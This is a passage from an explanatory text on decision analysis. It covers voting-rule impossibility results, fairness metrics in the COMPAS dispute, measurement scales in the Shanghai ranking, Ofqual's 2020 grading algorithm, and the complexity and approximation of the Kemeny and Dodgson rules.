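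These results still matter in practice. *Recommender Systems* (2023) describes the weighted average of similar users' ratings as the earliest form of collaborative filtering, and *Trust your neighbors* (Nikolakopoulos, Ning and colleagues, 2021) reports that such methods remain highly popular. Similar conflicts arise when recommendations are based on whom users trust. *Trust-based recommendation systems* proposes five axioms for such recommendations and proves that no system can satisfy them all.

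Pennock and colleagues concede that commercial designers may care more about accurate predictions than about axioms. But they reply that there is no agreed measure of accuracy, and that tests cover a limited number of cases whereas a theorem covers all of them. A designer needs both kinds of evidence, because a system can predict ratings well on average and still reorder a user's list whenever someone adds an unrelated title. In 2020 Tsoukiàs complained that no recommender system provider states how its system aggregates ratings, so outsiders cannot tell which properties the system has.

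### When fairness requirements conflict

Properties can also conflict when a method makes predictions about people. Suppose a tool flags defendants who seem likely to reoffend, and four numbers describe its performance in a given group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool does not flag.
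- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the tool flags anyway.

Any three of these numbers normally determine the fourth:

FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR)

This follows from counting the correct and wrong flags. Reoffenders make up a share p of the group, so the tool correctly flags p × (1−FNR) of the whole group. For each correct flag there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones, and multiplying the two gives the share of the whole group that is wrongly flagged. Dividing that by 1−p gives the share of non-reoffenders who are wrongly flagged.

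For example, a tool might be required to have a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in two groups with different base rates. The first group has 600 people, of whom 300 reoffend (p = 0.5). The second has 1,000 people, of whom 300 reoffend (p = 0.3). In each group the tool correctly flags 210 people and wrongly flags 140. The 140 are out of 300 people who do not reoffend in the first group and 700 in the second, so the false positive rates are 0.47 and 0.20.

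A designer could equalise the two error rates instead. With an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.3 in both groups, the PPV would be 0.78 in the first group and 0.6 in the second, so a flag would be less reliable in the second group. If the base rates differ and the tool flags some people correctly and others wrongly, the PPV, FPR and FNR cannot all be equal across the groups. Better programming cannot change this, although a more accurate tool can make the differences smaller.

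### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known dispute over such requirements concerns COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. It calculates a score from a questionnaire that has no question about race. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of several thousand people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. It treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

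| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend (FPR) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Not flagged, among those who reoffended (FNR) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged (PPV) | 63% | 59% |
| Reoffended, among all (p) | 51% | 39% |

ProPublica relied on the first two rows. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged as risky. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, relied on the third row. A flag meant nearly the same thing for both groups, since about six in ten flagged defendants in each group went on to reoffend.

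Both sides had their figures right. Given the base rates in the last row, a tool with equal PPVs in the two groups had to have different false positive rates, different false negative rates, or both. If the PPVs and false negative rates had been equal, the false positive rate for black defendants would have been about 1.6 times that for white defendants. ProPublica found a ratio of 1.9, so Northpointe could use the identity to explain why there was a gap, but not to justify its full size.

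Meinard and Tsoukiàs think the debate over whether COMPAS is fair is inconclusive, because incompatible definitions of fairness can support either answer. They think the problem was that the tool's makers imposed one idea of fairness opaquely, without discussion or justification. As a remedy, they want someone to actively seek criticisms of the tool and try to convince judges and others concerned, even if the procedure has to change as a result.

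This reading explains why the dispute did not end once both sides had published their numbers. But it may go too far in setting fairness aside, because people can still argue about which definition suits a particular use. A judge who wants to know what a flag means will look at the PPV. A defendant who would not have reoffended has more reason to care about the FPR, since a wrong prediction may keep them in jail. The defendant's concern matters a lot if a court uses the score to decide who stays in jail, but less if the court uses it only to offer voluntary help, since a wrong flag then does less harm.

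### Recording what was given up

Bellenguez and colleagues want analysts to know which properties each method satisfies, and to explain to the client what an impossibility theorem means for the problem at hand. Analysts should tell the client which partial solutions are available and which properties each one fails to satisfy. They should also ask themselves whether they could defend a technical choice in court or against a hostile colleague.

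In the emergency department, the analyst can begin by asking the head nurse and the staff what they expect of a voting rule, and write down each expectation with a small example of what would violate it. The next step is to check the candidate rules against the list:

| Property | Plurality | Borda count | Pairwise majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always produces a ranking | Yes | Yes | No, cycles can occur |
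| Never selects a pattern that loses every pairwise comparison | No | Yes | Yes |
| Selects a pattern that wins every pairwise comparison, if there is one | No | No | Yes |
| Ranks two patterns without regard to a third | No | No | Yes |
| Gives nobody a reason to misreport | No | No | Only under restrictions such as single-peaked preferences |

No method in the table satisfies every property listed, and no cleverer way of combining rankings will either, by Arrow's theorem. The department has to decide which property it can best do without. If it expects someone to withdraw a pattern late in the process, the Borda count is a risky choice. If it must have a result on the day of the vote, pairwise majority needs a backup rule for cycles, and the analyst should check which properties the two rules satisfy when combined.

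The analyst then records the decision before the nurses vote. An entry might read, "The head nurse chose the Borda count on 3 March after a staff meeting where two nurses objected. This method does not satisfy independence, so withdrawing a losing pattern can change the winner." For a risk score, the analyst would record the fairness requirement that the tool fails, the size of the gap between the groups, and the official who accepted it. The record lets the people affected direct their objections to whoever made the choice.

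The axioms have reduced many possible rules to a few, each with a known defect. They do not determine whether the head nurse, the hospital's management or the staff may choose among the remaining rules. The nurses could vote on it, but they would need a rule for that vote too.

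## Checking the measurement scales and the data

A rule with all the right properties will still give misleading results if it uses information that the numbers do not contain. When the head nurse adds up Borda points or a dispatcher adds up minutes, they assume something about what a point or a minute means. The analyst has to check that assumption and then how the numbers got into the file.

### What the numbers mean

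Scales differ in how far one can change the numbers without changing what they express. These changes are called permissible transformations.

- On an ordinal scale, only the order counts, so any recoding that preserves the order is permissible. The nurses' grades from poor to excellent could be 1, 2, 3, 4 or just as well 0, 3, 9, 10.
- On an interval scale, one may replace x by ax + b, with a > 0, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Comparisons of differences survive this. Ratios do not, since 20 and 10 degrees Celsius are 68 and 50 degrees Fahrenheit.
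- On a ratio scale, zero is fixed and one may only replace x by ax, with a > 0. Forty minutes of driving is twice as long as twenty, and it still is in hours.

To test whether a conclusion is meaningful, the analyst applies a permissible transformation and checks whether the conclusion changes. Suppose three people rate two items from 1 to 5. Item X gets 4, 4, 4 and item Y gets 5, 5, 1, so X has the higher mean, 4 against 3.67. If the ratings are only ordinal, the analyst may recode 5 as 7, since this preserves their order. Now Y has the higher mean, 5 against 4. The medians rank Y first both times, because the median of an odd number of ratings depends only on their order.

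Averaging ratings is common and often harmless. The mean is defensible if the steps between ratings are about equal, and here the analyst can calculate how equal they need to be. X stays ahead on the mean as long as the code for the top rating is below 5.5, which means that the step from 4 to 5 is worth less than one and a half times each of the other steps. The median isn't automatically a better choice than the mean. The lowest rating is just as meaningful on an ordinal scale, and X ranks first on it. The lowest rating may be the right measure to use when one nurse cannot bear a shift pattern.

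The type of scale also matters when public bodies share out scarce places. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, compare two simple schemes. A hierarchical scheme serves the neediest category first, then the next, until the places run out. It needs only an ordinal scale. A weighted scheme gives each category a share proportional to its weight, which requires a ratio scale. With 40 housing places and weights of 3 for high need and 1 for low need, the categories get 30 and 10. If an official recodes 3 as 7 when nobody's need has changed, the split becomes 35 and 5.

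Even on a ratio scale, two meaningful comparisons can support opposite conclusions. Moon and Guha prove that under a hierarchical scheme the ratio between two groups' chances can grow without limit as places become scarce. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants. The top category contains 19 people from the first group and 1 from the second, and the next category contains 51 and 29. With 100 places, 70 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second get one, a gap of 40 points and a ratio of 2.3. With 20 places, the figures are 19 percent and 1 percent, so the gap shrinks to 18 points while the ratio rises to 19. An agency that publishes only the gap could present the cut in places as progress.

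### What a weighted sum assumes

Analysts often combine several criteria in a weighted sum, V(a) = w₁g₁(a) + w₂g₂(a) + …, where gᵢ(a) is the performance of option a on criterion i. A gain of w₁/w₂ units on the second criterion then exactly offsets a loss of one unit on the first, whatever the option's performance on either. The client must therefore accept that the criteria can be traded against each other. Bellenguez and colleagues hold that an analyst should not use an additive model with a client who rejects this. A hospital, for instance, may refuse to accept more infections in return for any amount of savings.

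The weights are exchange rates, so they depend on the units. If the owner of the delivery firm would accept two more minutes of driving to save a euro of fuel, the analyst can minimise minutes plus two times euros. If driving time is recorded in hours, its weight must be 60 instead of 1. In general, replacing gᵢ by aᵢgᵢ + bᵢ preserves the ranking only if wᵢ becomes wᵢ/aᵢ (or if all the weights change by a further common factor). The analyst should therefore ask clients how many minutes a euro is worth, since it makes little sense to ask how "important" each criterion is and use the answers as weights.

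### The Shanghai ranking

*Should you believe in the Shanghai ranking?* (Billaut, Bouyssou and Vincke, 2009) shows what happens when someone forgets this. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have published the ranking since 2003, and governments took it seriously. In 2007 the French president instructed his minister to get two institutions into the world's top 20. The 2008 edition, which the paper examines, used six weighted criteria: alumni with a Nobel Prize or Fields Medal (10 percent), staff with such a prize (20 percent), highly cited researchers (20 percent), papers in *Nature* and *Science* (20 percent), papers in citation indexes (20 percent), and the total of the other five per member of academic staff (10 percent). On each criterion the best university got 100 points and the others scored in proportion.

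This rescaling changes the units every year, while the weights stay the same. In the critique's example, eight universities compete on two criteria with equal weights. University h leads on both, and its figure on the second criterion rises from 500 to 700. Four of the eight are enough to see the effect:

| University | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Total score before | Total score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
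| h | 2,000 | 500, then 700 | 100 | 100 |
| a | 160 | 435 | 47.5 | 35.1 |
| d | 880 | 240 | 46.0 | 39.1 |
| g | 1,600 | 45 | 44.5 | 43.2 |

Before the change, a ranks second and g last. Afterwards, g ranks second and a last, and the five universities between them are also in reverse order, although only h has changed. One point on the second criterion now represents 7 units instead of 5. To keep the original trade-off between the two criteria, the weights would have had to change from 0.50 each to about 0.42 and 0.58.

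Billaut and colleagues admit that they chose these numbers with care. Their example still matches the real ranking in one respect. Harvard had the top score on five of the six criteria in 2008, so any change in those scores altered the effective weights for every other university. Reasonable weights can also produce very different orders in the example. Before h improves, the seven other universities reverse their order as soon as the weight of the first criterion passes 0.52. In the real ranking, scores lay close together below the top 100.

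A fixed unit for each criterion would repair this fault, but a weighted sum can still make it impossible for a balanced option to win. Suppose three options score (5, 19), (20, 4) and (11, 11). The third is the most balanced, and many clients would want it. If the weights sum to 1, the third option beats the first only when the first criterion's weight is above 0.57, and beats the second only when that weight is below 0.44. No weight meets both conditions, so a client who wants the third option cannot make it win by adjusting the weights.

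The sixth criterion raises a different problem because it measures how much a university produces per head, while the other five measure how much it produces in total. Billaut and colleagues compare combining the two kinds of measure to averaging a country's national product with its national product per person. The result measures neither the country's total wealth nor how rich its inhabitants are.

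The ranking has changed little since then. The 2024 edition covered 1,000 universities instead of 500, but it kept the six criteria, their weights and the yearly rescaling of scores relative to the best university.

### Following the data from collection to use

Tsoukiàs calls data the raw material of automated recommendations and wants someone to certify the whole pipeline of collecting, storing and retrieving them. An analyst who cannot get a certificate can at least check each stage in order.

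Errors in data collection tend to show up as differences that depend on who did the counting. The Shanghai group took staff numbers from various national agencies, which may not count visiting or emeritus professors in the same way. A university could then look productive because its agency counts fewer people. To check for such errors, the analyst can collect a sample again in another way, or let the people or institutions the data describe check their own entries. Universities could not check theirs because the Shanghai group did not publish its raw data.

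Linking records from different sources can miss true matches and make false ones. For example, Brussels has two universities whose names both translate as "Free University of Brussels", and they share a postcode. The bibliometrician Anthony van Raan estimated that matching loses 7 percent of citations on average and up to 30 percent in some fields. In the table, a 7 percent loss on the second criterion would move university a from second place to last if the other universities' figures stayed the same. The analyst should check a sample of matches by hand and compute the match rate separately for each group, because a high average can hide a group whose records are rarely matched.

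Often the data contain only a label that stands in for what one wants to know. The Shanghai ranking measures the quality of education solely by prizes won by alumni, though a prize may come decades after the degree. The label for staff is no better, since Einstein's Nobel prize counts for the University of Berlin, where he was when he received it, although he did his famous early work while employed at the Swiss patent office. Berlin now has two universities that both claimed the prize, and their positions in the ranking depended markedly on which of them got it. A label is weak if replacing it with another defensible one changes the result, which is easy to test. A better test is to assess a sample of cases directly and see how often the label agrees with the assessment.

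Missing cases are harder to notice because the file has no record of them. A city that trains a welfare-fraud model on past investigations, as Amsterdam did, has no outcomes for people whom officials never investigated. The analyst can look for groups that are scarcer in the data than in the population, and then calculate how much the missing cases could change the result. If 80 of 100 patients answer a survey and 48 of them are satisfied, the satisfaction rate is 60 percent among those who answered, but it could be from 48 to 68 percent among all 100. If the recommendation is the same at 48 percent as at 68 percent, it does not depend on the missing answers.

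Data also become outdated. The Shanghai criteria combine prizes from a whole century with citations from twenty years and papers from a single year, so a university's total describes no particular period. If a predictive model's data are outdated, its errors grow on recent cases. Analysts usually test for this by fitting the model on earlier years and predicting the latest one. Even a model that passes may fail in exceptional circumstances, and Bellenguez and colleagues ask analysts to tell the client what to do then.

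Accuracy tests cannot show whether someone had a right to use the data. Tsoukiàs argues that data belong to nobody in particular, but that people and groups can have rights over them, which they might trade under clear contracts. He doubts that such trade is fair at present, because one person's data are worth a tiny fraction of what the data of millions are worth, and the industry knows far more than the person does. This kind of fault is discovered when somebody objects, which may be long after launch. Before then, the analyst can list where each field came from, for what purpose and with whose permission, and run the model without the doubtful fields. If the recommendations barely change, the client can leave those fields out.

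### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams because of COVID-19, and England's exam regulator, Ofqual, had to produce grades for students who had not sat them. *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (Ofqual, 2020) describes the method in enough detail to follow one school through it. The A level is the important case. Students take it at 18, universities base their offers on it, and its grades run from A* down to E.

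For each subject, teachers supplied the grade they thought each student would have got and a ranking of the students. The regulator added the school's results from the previous three years and the students' own results in GCSEs, the exams taken at 16. It did not want to use the teachers' grades directly because they would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7 percent in 2019 to 13.9 percent. Almost all the teachers the regulator interviewed said they had imagined each student on a good day. Some schools were also more optimistic than others, so using their grades would have been unfair to students of stricter teachers.

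For the regulator's example school, with 35 students in the subject, the nine steps work like this at grade B:

1. Count the school's past results. Of 89 students, 38 got a B or better, so c = 42.7 percent.
2. Divide students nationally into ten bands by their GCSE results and record how each band did in the subject. In the top band 94.5 percent got a B or better, in the fifth 26.3 percent.
3. Use these shares to predict what the school's past students should have achieved: p = 38.3 percent.
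4. Do the same for this year's students: q = 43.7 percent. They are somewhat stronger.
5. Find the share of students with linked GCSE results, in the past and this year, and take the lower figure: r = 31/35, or 0.89.
6. Adjust the school's record for the change in its students: c + r(q − p) = 42.7 + 0.89 × 5.4 = 47.5 percent.
7. Apply this percentage to the teachers' ranking. It amounts to 16.6 students, so the top 17 get a B or better.
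8. Give everyone a notional mark to show who is closest to a boundary. With grade B starting at 400, the 17th student gets about 401 and the 18th about 392.
9. Shift the boundaries for the whole country until the national results are in line with the national prediction.

None of these steps uses the teachers' grades, so it would have made no difference if the teacher had given the 18th student an A.

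Small classes were an exception, because a few past results predict little. The regulator measured class size by the harmonic mean of this year's entry (n₁) and the total entry in the past data (n₂), H = 1/(0.5/n₁ + 0.5/n₂). If H was below 5, students got their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, the nine steps applied in full. In between, the regulator mixed the teachers' grades with the calculated ones, giving the teachers' grades a weight of (15 − H)/10. For example, a subject with six students this year and eighteen over the past three years has H = 9, so the teachers' grades counted for 60 percent.

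This was statistically reasonable, but it meant that the teachers' optimism affected grades in some subjects and not in others. The full statistical treatment applied to 71 percent of the schools and colleges that entered students for mathematics, but to under 3 percent of those that entered students for Latin. Among students with linked GCSE results, the share with an A or A* exceeded the national prediction by 0.4 percentage points in mathematics and 19.7 in Latin.

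The linking of students to their GCSE results also varied by subject. The share of schools with no linked students was 4.5 percent in biology and 75 percent in Chinese. For those schools r is zero, so unless the class was small, the formula repeated the school's past results.

To measure accuracy, Ofqual predicted the 2019 grades from earlier years and compared them with the actual grades. The predictions were exactly right for 65 percent of students in biology, 61 percent in mathematics, 42 percent in German and 27 percent in Italian, and within one grade for 98, 96, 87 and 75 percent respectively. The test ranked students by their actual exam marks, which tended to overstate the accuracy to expect in 2020, when teachers provided the ranking. It also applied the statistics to tiny classes, which tended to understate it. Ofqual points out that ordinary marking is imprecise too, and that the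 chance of getting the grade a senior examiner would have given lies in a similar range. It also found only very small links between a school's prediction errors and the sex, ethnicity or poverty of its students.

On 13 August students received their A-level grades. Of 718,276 grades, 39.1 percent were lower than the teacher's, 58.7 percent were the same and 2.2 percent were higher. About 281,000 grades were lowered, some 25,000 of them by two grades or more. Students protested, and the government gave way. According to a notice on the *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020), the decision to award the teachers' grades came on 17 August. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that students finally got the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one.

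The data could support a forecast of a school's results, with an error that the regulator had measured, but not a forecast for an unusual student. If a school had had no A* in three years and its intake had not changed, step 6 predicted zero A* grades and step 7 awarded none, however brilliant the school's top-ranked student was. Cleaner data would not have helped, because the student had never sat the exam.

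The protesters objected to losing a grade because of how earlier students at their school had done, and they would have objected to a more accurate model of the same kind. The grades that replaced the calculated ones did not rest on better evidence. The regulator could not test the teachers' grades against real results, and it had called the national totals they implied "implausibly high". Students with cautious teachers now competed for university places against students with less cautious ones.

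### How often the recommendation changes

The regulator did vary some of its own choices. It simulated three pairs of thresholds for small classes, assuming that teachers would place 30 percent of students one grade too high. The share of A-level grades at A or above exceeded the prediction by 0.43 percentage points with thresholds of 1 and 10, 0.89 with 5 and 15 (the pair it adopted), and 1.51 with 10 and 20. A student would want to know how often her own grade changes, but these are national totals, which can stay nearly constant while many individual grades change.

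A robustness check should therefore count changes in the recommendation itself. For example, the delivery firm's model gives 312 minutes for the eastern tour, which crosses the ring road twice, and 327 minutes for the western tour, which has a lunch stop. The data are uncertain because each crossing may take d minutes longer than the model assumes. The exchange rate between the lunch stop and driving time is also uncertain, and the firm may regard the stop as worth v minutes of driving. The eastern tour is better if 312 + 2d < 327 − v, or equivalently if 2d + v < 15.

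Suppose records of past rounds put d between 0 and 10, and the owner and driver, after some argument, put v between 0 and 16. The analyst can then run the comparison across both ranges:

| Value of the lunch stop (v) | d = 0 | d = 2 | d = 4 | d = 6 | d = 8 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | East | East | East | East | West | West |
| 4 minutes | East | East | East | West | West | West |
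| 8 minutes | East | East | West | West | West | West |
| 12 minutes | East | West | West | West | West | West |
| 16 minutes | West | West | West | West | West | West |

The original model recommended the eastern tour, which wins in only 10 of the 30 cases. This does not mean that it has a one-in-three chance of being the better tour, because the count depends on the ranges and treats every combination as equally likely. An analyst who wanted a particular answer could get it by stretching one of the ranges. The analyst should therefore justify the ranges in writing before running the check.

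The pattern in the table is more useful than the count. If the lunch stop is worth 15 minutes or more, the western tour is at least as good however light the traffic is, and the firm does not need to measure anything. If the stop is worth nothing, the choice depends on the delay at each crossing, which the firm could determine from a few weeks of the van's records. The easiest next step is probably to ask the driver how many minutes the lunch stop is worth.

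## Checking that the method can be computed

The delivery firm's analyst can compare two tours by hand. Comparing every possible sequence of twelve customers takes a computer, and adding a thirteenth customer multiplies the number of sequences by thirteen. Before promising a client the best solution, the analyst should find out how fast the work grows with the size of the problem.

### Polynomial time, exponential time and NP-hardness

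An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. A problem is tractable if some polynomial-time algorithm solves it. Doubling n multiplies n³ by eight. An exponential algorithm may need 2ⁿ steps, so each additional item doubles the work. The covering problem of Colorni and Tsoukiàs has a yes-or-no choice for each district, so 20 districts give 2²⁰ plans, or about a million. Sixty districts give about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ plans, whereas an algorithm that takes n³ steps would need 216,000 steps for n = 60.

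For many practical problems, nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm, and NP-hardness gives a reason to doubt that one exists. P is the class of yes/no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which it can check a proof of "yes" in polynomial time. "Can five facilities cover the city?" belongs to NP because a plan that does so is easy to check, even if it took a long time to find. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every question in NP. Covering a city with the fewest facilities and finding the shortest tour are both NP-hard.

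If P differs from NP, which has not been proved, no fast algorithm can solve every input of an NP-hard problem exactly. The client's own input may still be easy or small. For twelve customers, a program can work out the best way to visit each of the 4,096 subsets from the best ways to visit smaller subsets, so the firm can have its shortest tour at once. For large rounds, as Bellenguez and colleagues note, the known exact methods can take too long, and analysts settle for tours close to the optimum.

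### Kemeny's rule

The rule for combining rankings that John Kemeny proposed in 1959 illustrates the difficulty well. It selects the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters. A disagreement occurs each time a voter prefers x to y but the ranking puts y above x.

Take the seven examiners whose majorities formed a cycle. Three rank the candidates A-B-C-D, two C-A-B-D, one B-D-C-A and one B-C-D-A. Majorities prefer each of the other candidates to D, so moving D to the bottom of a ranking can only reduce the disagreements. That leaves six rankings to compare:

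| Ranking | A and B | B and C | A and C | Pairs with D | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C-D | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| B-C-A-D | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| C-A-B-D | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| A-C-B-D | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 14 |
| B-A-C-D | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 14 |
| C-B-A-D | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 16 |

Kemeny's rule selects A-B-C-D. This ranking breaks the cycle at its weakest point by going against the four examiners who prefer C to A. The Borda count had put B first.

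Kemeny's rule has strong properties. It ranks an option first if that option beats every other in pairwise comparisons (a Condorcet winner). If it gives the same ranking for two separate groups of voters, it also gives that ranking when their votes are combined. Arrow's theorem implies that the rule must violate at least one of the theorem's conditions, and it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

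The calculation was short because there were only four candidates. Ten options have 3,628,800 possible rankings, and 20 have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. A computer that checked a billion rankings per second would need about 77 years to check every ranking of 20 options. Working through subsets of the options instead leaves about a million cases, which a computer can handle easily, but this method is also too slow for 60 options.

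Researchers have known since 1989 that computing Kemeny's rule is NP-hard when the number of voters can vary. With two voters it is easy, because either voter's own ranking is optimal. In 2001 Dwork and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard with four voters and asked about three, a question that stayed open for 25 years. *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026) proves that three voters are enough for hardness, building on a construction that OpenAI's model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra produced in July 2026. Peters simplified the construction and formalised its correctness in the proof checker Lean. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (Madarasi, 2026) proves the same result independently.

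Both proofs start from Max-Cut, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. They convert any network into three ballots, and the best ranking for those ballots gives the best division of the network. A fast algorithm for three voters would therefore solve Max-Cut quickly, and with it every problem in NP. Even a panel of three interviewers can produce a hard case if there are many applicants.

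Madarasi also shows that checking whether a given ranking is optimal is intractable if P differs from NP, so a client who buys a ranking labelled "optimal" may have no quick way to test the label. However, if more than two thirds of the voters agree on every pair, the majorities form a ranking, and that ranking is the only optimum. This is because a cycle of three majorities would require each voter to agree, on average, with more than 3 × 2/3 = 2 of its comparisons, and no voter can agree with more than two.

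### What exact solvers manage

Real ballots often contain enough agreement to settle the order of most pairs before the search for an optimal ranking begins. In *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules*, Phung and Hamel (2025) look for pairs in which x's lead over y is larger than any gain a ranking could make by putting y above x with other options in between. No optimal ranking puts y above x in such a pair. Each settled pair leaves fewer options that could stand between the members of other pairs, so the test can be repeated until it settles no more pairs.

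In their example, four voters rank eight options. An older version of the test settles 13 of the 28 pairs, and their version settles 11 more, which leaves eight of the 40,320 possible rankings. All eight are optimal, with 35 disagreements each, but option 2 comes first in six and option 3 in two. A program that printed one optimal ranking would hide this tie, and the client might think its winner was the only possible one.

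An integer-programming solver then orders the pairs that the test does not settle. The program has a variable for each pair of options x and y, equal to 1 if x comes before y and 0 otherwise, and constraints that exclude cycles. Phung and Hamel combine the test and the solver to solve problems with up to a thousand options. The size of problem an analyst can solve with other data depends on the ballots, because the test settles few pairs when votes are close.

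Solvers also calculate a lower bound, a number of disagreements that no ranking can go below. For the seven examiners, siding with the majority on every pair gives a simple bound of 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 10. The cycle makes 10 unattainable, so a ranking with 11 must be optimal. A good bound can therefore prove that a particular ranking is optimal, even though no fast test can do this in every case.

### An approximation is a different method

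When an exact solution takes too long, the analyst can use a faster algorithm with a guarantee. *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (Phung and Hamel, 2026) compares several. The footrule method minimises the total number of places by which options are out of position, and it never produces more than twice the minimum number of disagreements. The Copeland method ranks options by how many others they beat, and it never produces more than four times the minimum. But of the existing methods the paper lists, only Copeland always ranks a Condorcet winner first.

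A small example shows why the guarantee is not enough. Five buyers at a hospital rank four suppliers. Two buyers rank them X-W-Y-Z, two Y-W-Z-X, and one Z-W-Y-X. Everyone puts W second, and W beats X and Y by 3 to 2 and Z by 4 to 1. Kemeny's rule gives W-Y-Z-X, with 10 disagreements. The footrule method gives Y-W-Z-X, because moving W to first would put it one place off on all five ballots. This ranking has 11 disagreements, only 10 percent above the minimum, but it gives the contract to Y instead of W.

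Copeland finds the optimal ranking here. But with the seven examiners, A, B and C each beat two others, so they tie. If the software breaks the tie as C-B-A, the result has 16 disagreements instead of 11.

### What approximations of Dodgson's rule keep

The most thorough study of how approximation affects a method's properties concerns a voting rule that Charles Dodgson suggested in 1876. An option's Dodgson score is the smallest number of swaps of adjacent options on the ballots that would make it beat every other option, and the option with the lowest score wins. If three voters rank a-b-c, b-a-c and a-c-b, then a scores 0 because it already beats both others, b scores 1 and c scores 3.

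Dodgson's rule is NP-hard to compute, and it also has defects unrelated to computation. It is not monotonic, so a winner can lose because some voters move it up. It is also not homogeneous, so copying every ballot the same number of times can change the winner. In one profile with twelve voters, a wins because it needs 3 swaps and d needs 4. If each ballot appears three times, a needs 7 swaps and d only 6. This happens because d is tied with two opponents. One extra vote breaks a tie however many voters there are, but the number of votes needed to reverse a defeat grows with the electorate.

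Caragiannis, Covey and colleagues (2012), in *On the approximability of Dodgson and Young elections*, give two fast algorithms whose scores are at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(m−1) times the true score, where m is the number of options. For ten options, the factor is 2.8. One is a greedy algorithm that repeatedly makes the move that overtakes the most remaining opponents per swap. The other solves the problem with fractional moves allowed and scales up the result.

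The greedy and fractional algorithms have the same guarantee, but only the greedy one can worsen an option's score when voters move that option up. In one example with six voters, four of them move an option up by two places, and its greedy score worsens from 7 to 10 although its true score stays at 7. An analyst who compared only speed and accuracy would see no reason to prefer the fractional algorithm.

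*Socially Desirable Approximations for Dodgson's Voting Rule* (Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues, 2014) treats each approximation as a voting rule in its own right and examines which properties it can have. The table applies the results to ten options. The second column gives the guarantee, which is the largest number of swaps the elected option may need, as a multiple of the minimum number.

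| Method | Guarantee | Polynomial time | Monotonic | Homogeneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodgson's rule | 1 | No, if P differs from NP | No | No |
| Greedy algorithm | 2.8 | Yes | No | No |
| Fractional algorithm | 2.8 | Yes | No | No |
| Dodgson's rule made monotonic | 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Fractional algorithm made monotonic | 5.7 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tideman's simplified rule | 63 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

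Tideman's rule adds up the margins by which an option loses to its opponents. Its guarantee looks very weak, since its factor grows with the number of options. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that the factor of every homogeneous approximation must grow in about the same way, even with unlimited computing time. They also prove that no monotonic approximation can guarantee a factor below 2. Requiring some other properties makes the guarantee useless. For example, if a rule never elects an option that loses to every other, its factor must grow with the number of voters.

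All these approximations elect a Condorcet winner when there is one, because such an option has a Dodgson score of 0 and any multiple of 0 is still 0. This argument does not apply to Kemeny's rule, because even the best ranking usually has some disagreements, so the footrule method can fail to choose supplier W.

It is less clear how much the approximations matter in practice. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even to tell whether an option is Dodgson's only winner or close to the bottom of Dodgson's ranking. They later argued that this difficulty arises when the options have very similar scores, so Dodgson himself would have had little reason to mind which one won. *Dodgson's Rule Approximations and Absurdity* (2010) concludes that two simpler variants would almost certainly pick the same winner as the original. Losing bidders may still care about a narrow result.

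### When travel times change during the day

In route planning, the choice of model can determine whether a fast algorithm gives the right answer. Finding the quickest route between two addresses is much easier than ordering the stops of a tour. The standard method for finding the quickest route, Dijkstra's algorithm, records the earliest arrival at each junction and discards later ones. This works when travel times are fixed, because reaching a junction later never helps.

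Suppose the van leaves the depot at 8:00 and can reach a junction in 10 minutes by the main road or 15 minutes by a side road. A single road leads from there to the customer. According to the firm's data, this road takes 30 minutes if the van enters it before 8:15 and 10 minutes from 8:15 on.

| Way to the junction | At the junction | Last road | At the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 8:10 | 30 minutes | 8:40 |
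| Side road | 8:15 | 10 minutes | 8:25 |

The algorithm keeps the arrival at 8:10, discards the one at 8:15 and recommends a route that gets there 15 minutes late. The argument for the algorithm is valid again if leaving later never means arriving earlier. In symbols, if a road takes τ(t) minutes for a van that enters it at time t, then t + τ(t) must never fall as t increases. Here it falls from 8:40 to 8:25.

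If the van can park at the junction, it can take the main road, wait five minutes and arrive at 8:25. A program that allows for waiting satisfies the condition and stays fast. If the van cannot wait, the program has to keep the later arrivals too, and their number can double at every junction the van can reach in two ways.

Often the better remedy is to correct the data. Suppose a van enters the road at 8:10, when traffic is slow enough that the whole road would take half an hour, and the traffic clears at 8:15. The van has covered a sixth of the road by then, and the rest takes about eight minutes at the higher speed, so it arrives shortly after 8:23 rather than at 8:40. If the model stores speeds that change for everyone on the road at once, a later van cannot overtake an earlier one, and the fast algorithm correctly recommends the main road. The firm has to collect speeds instead of average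 journey times, which is more work.

### Learning preferences from examples

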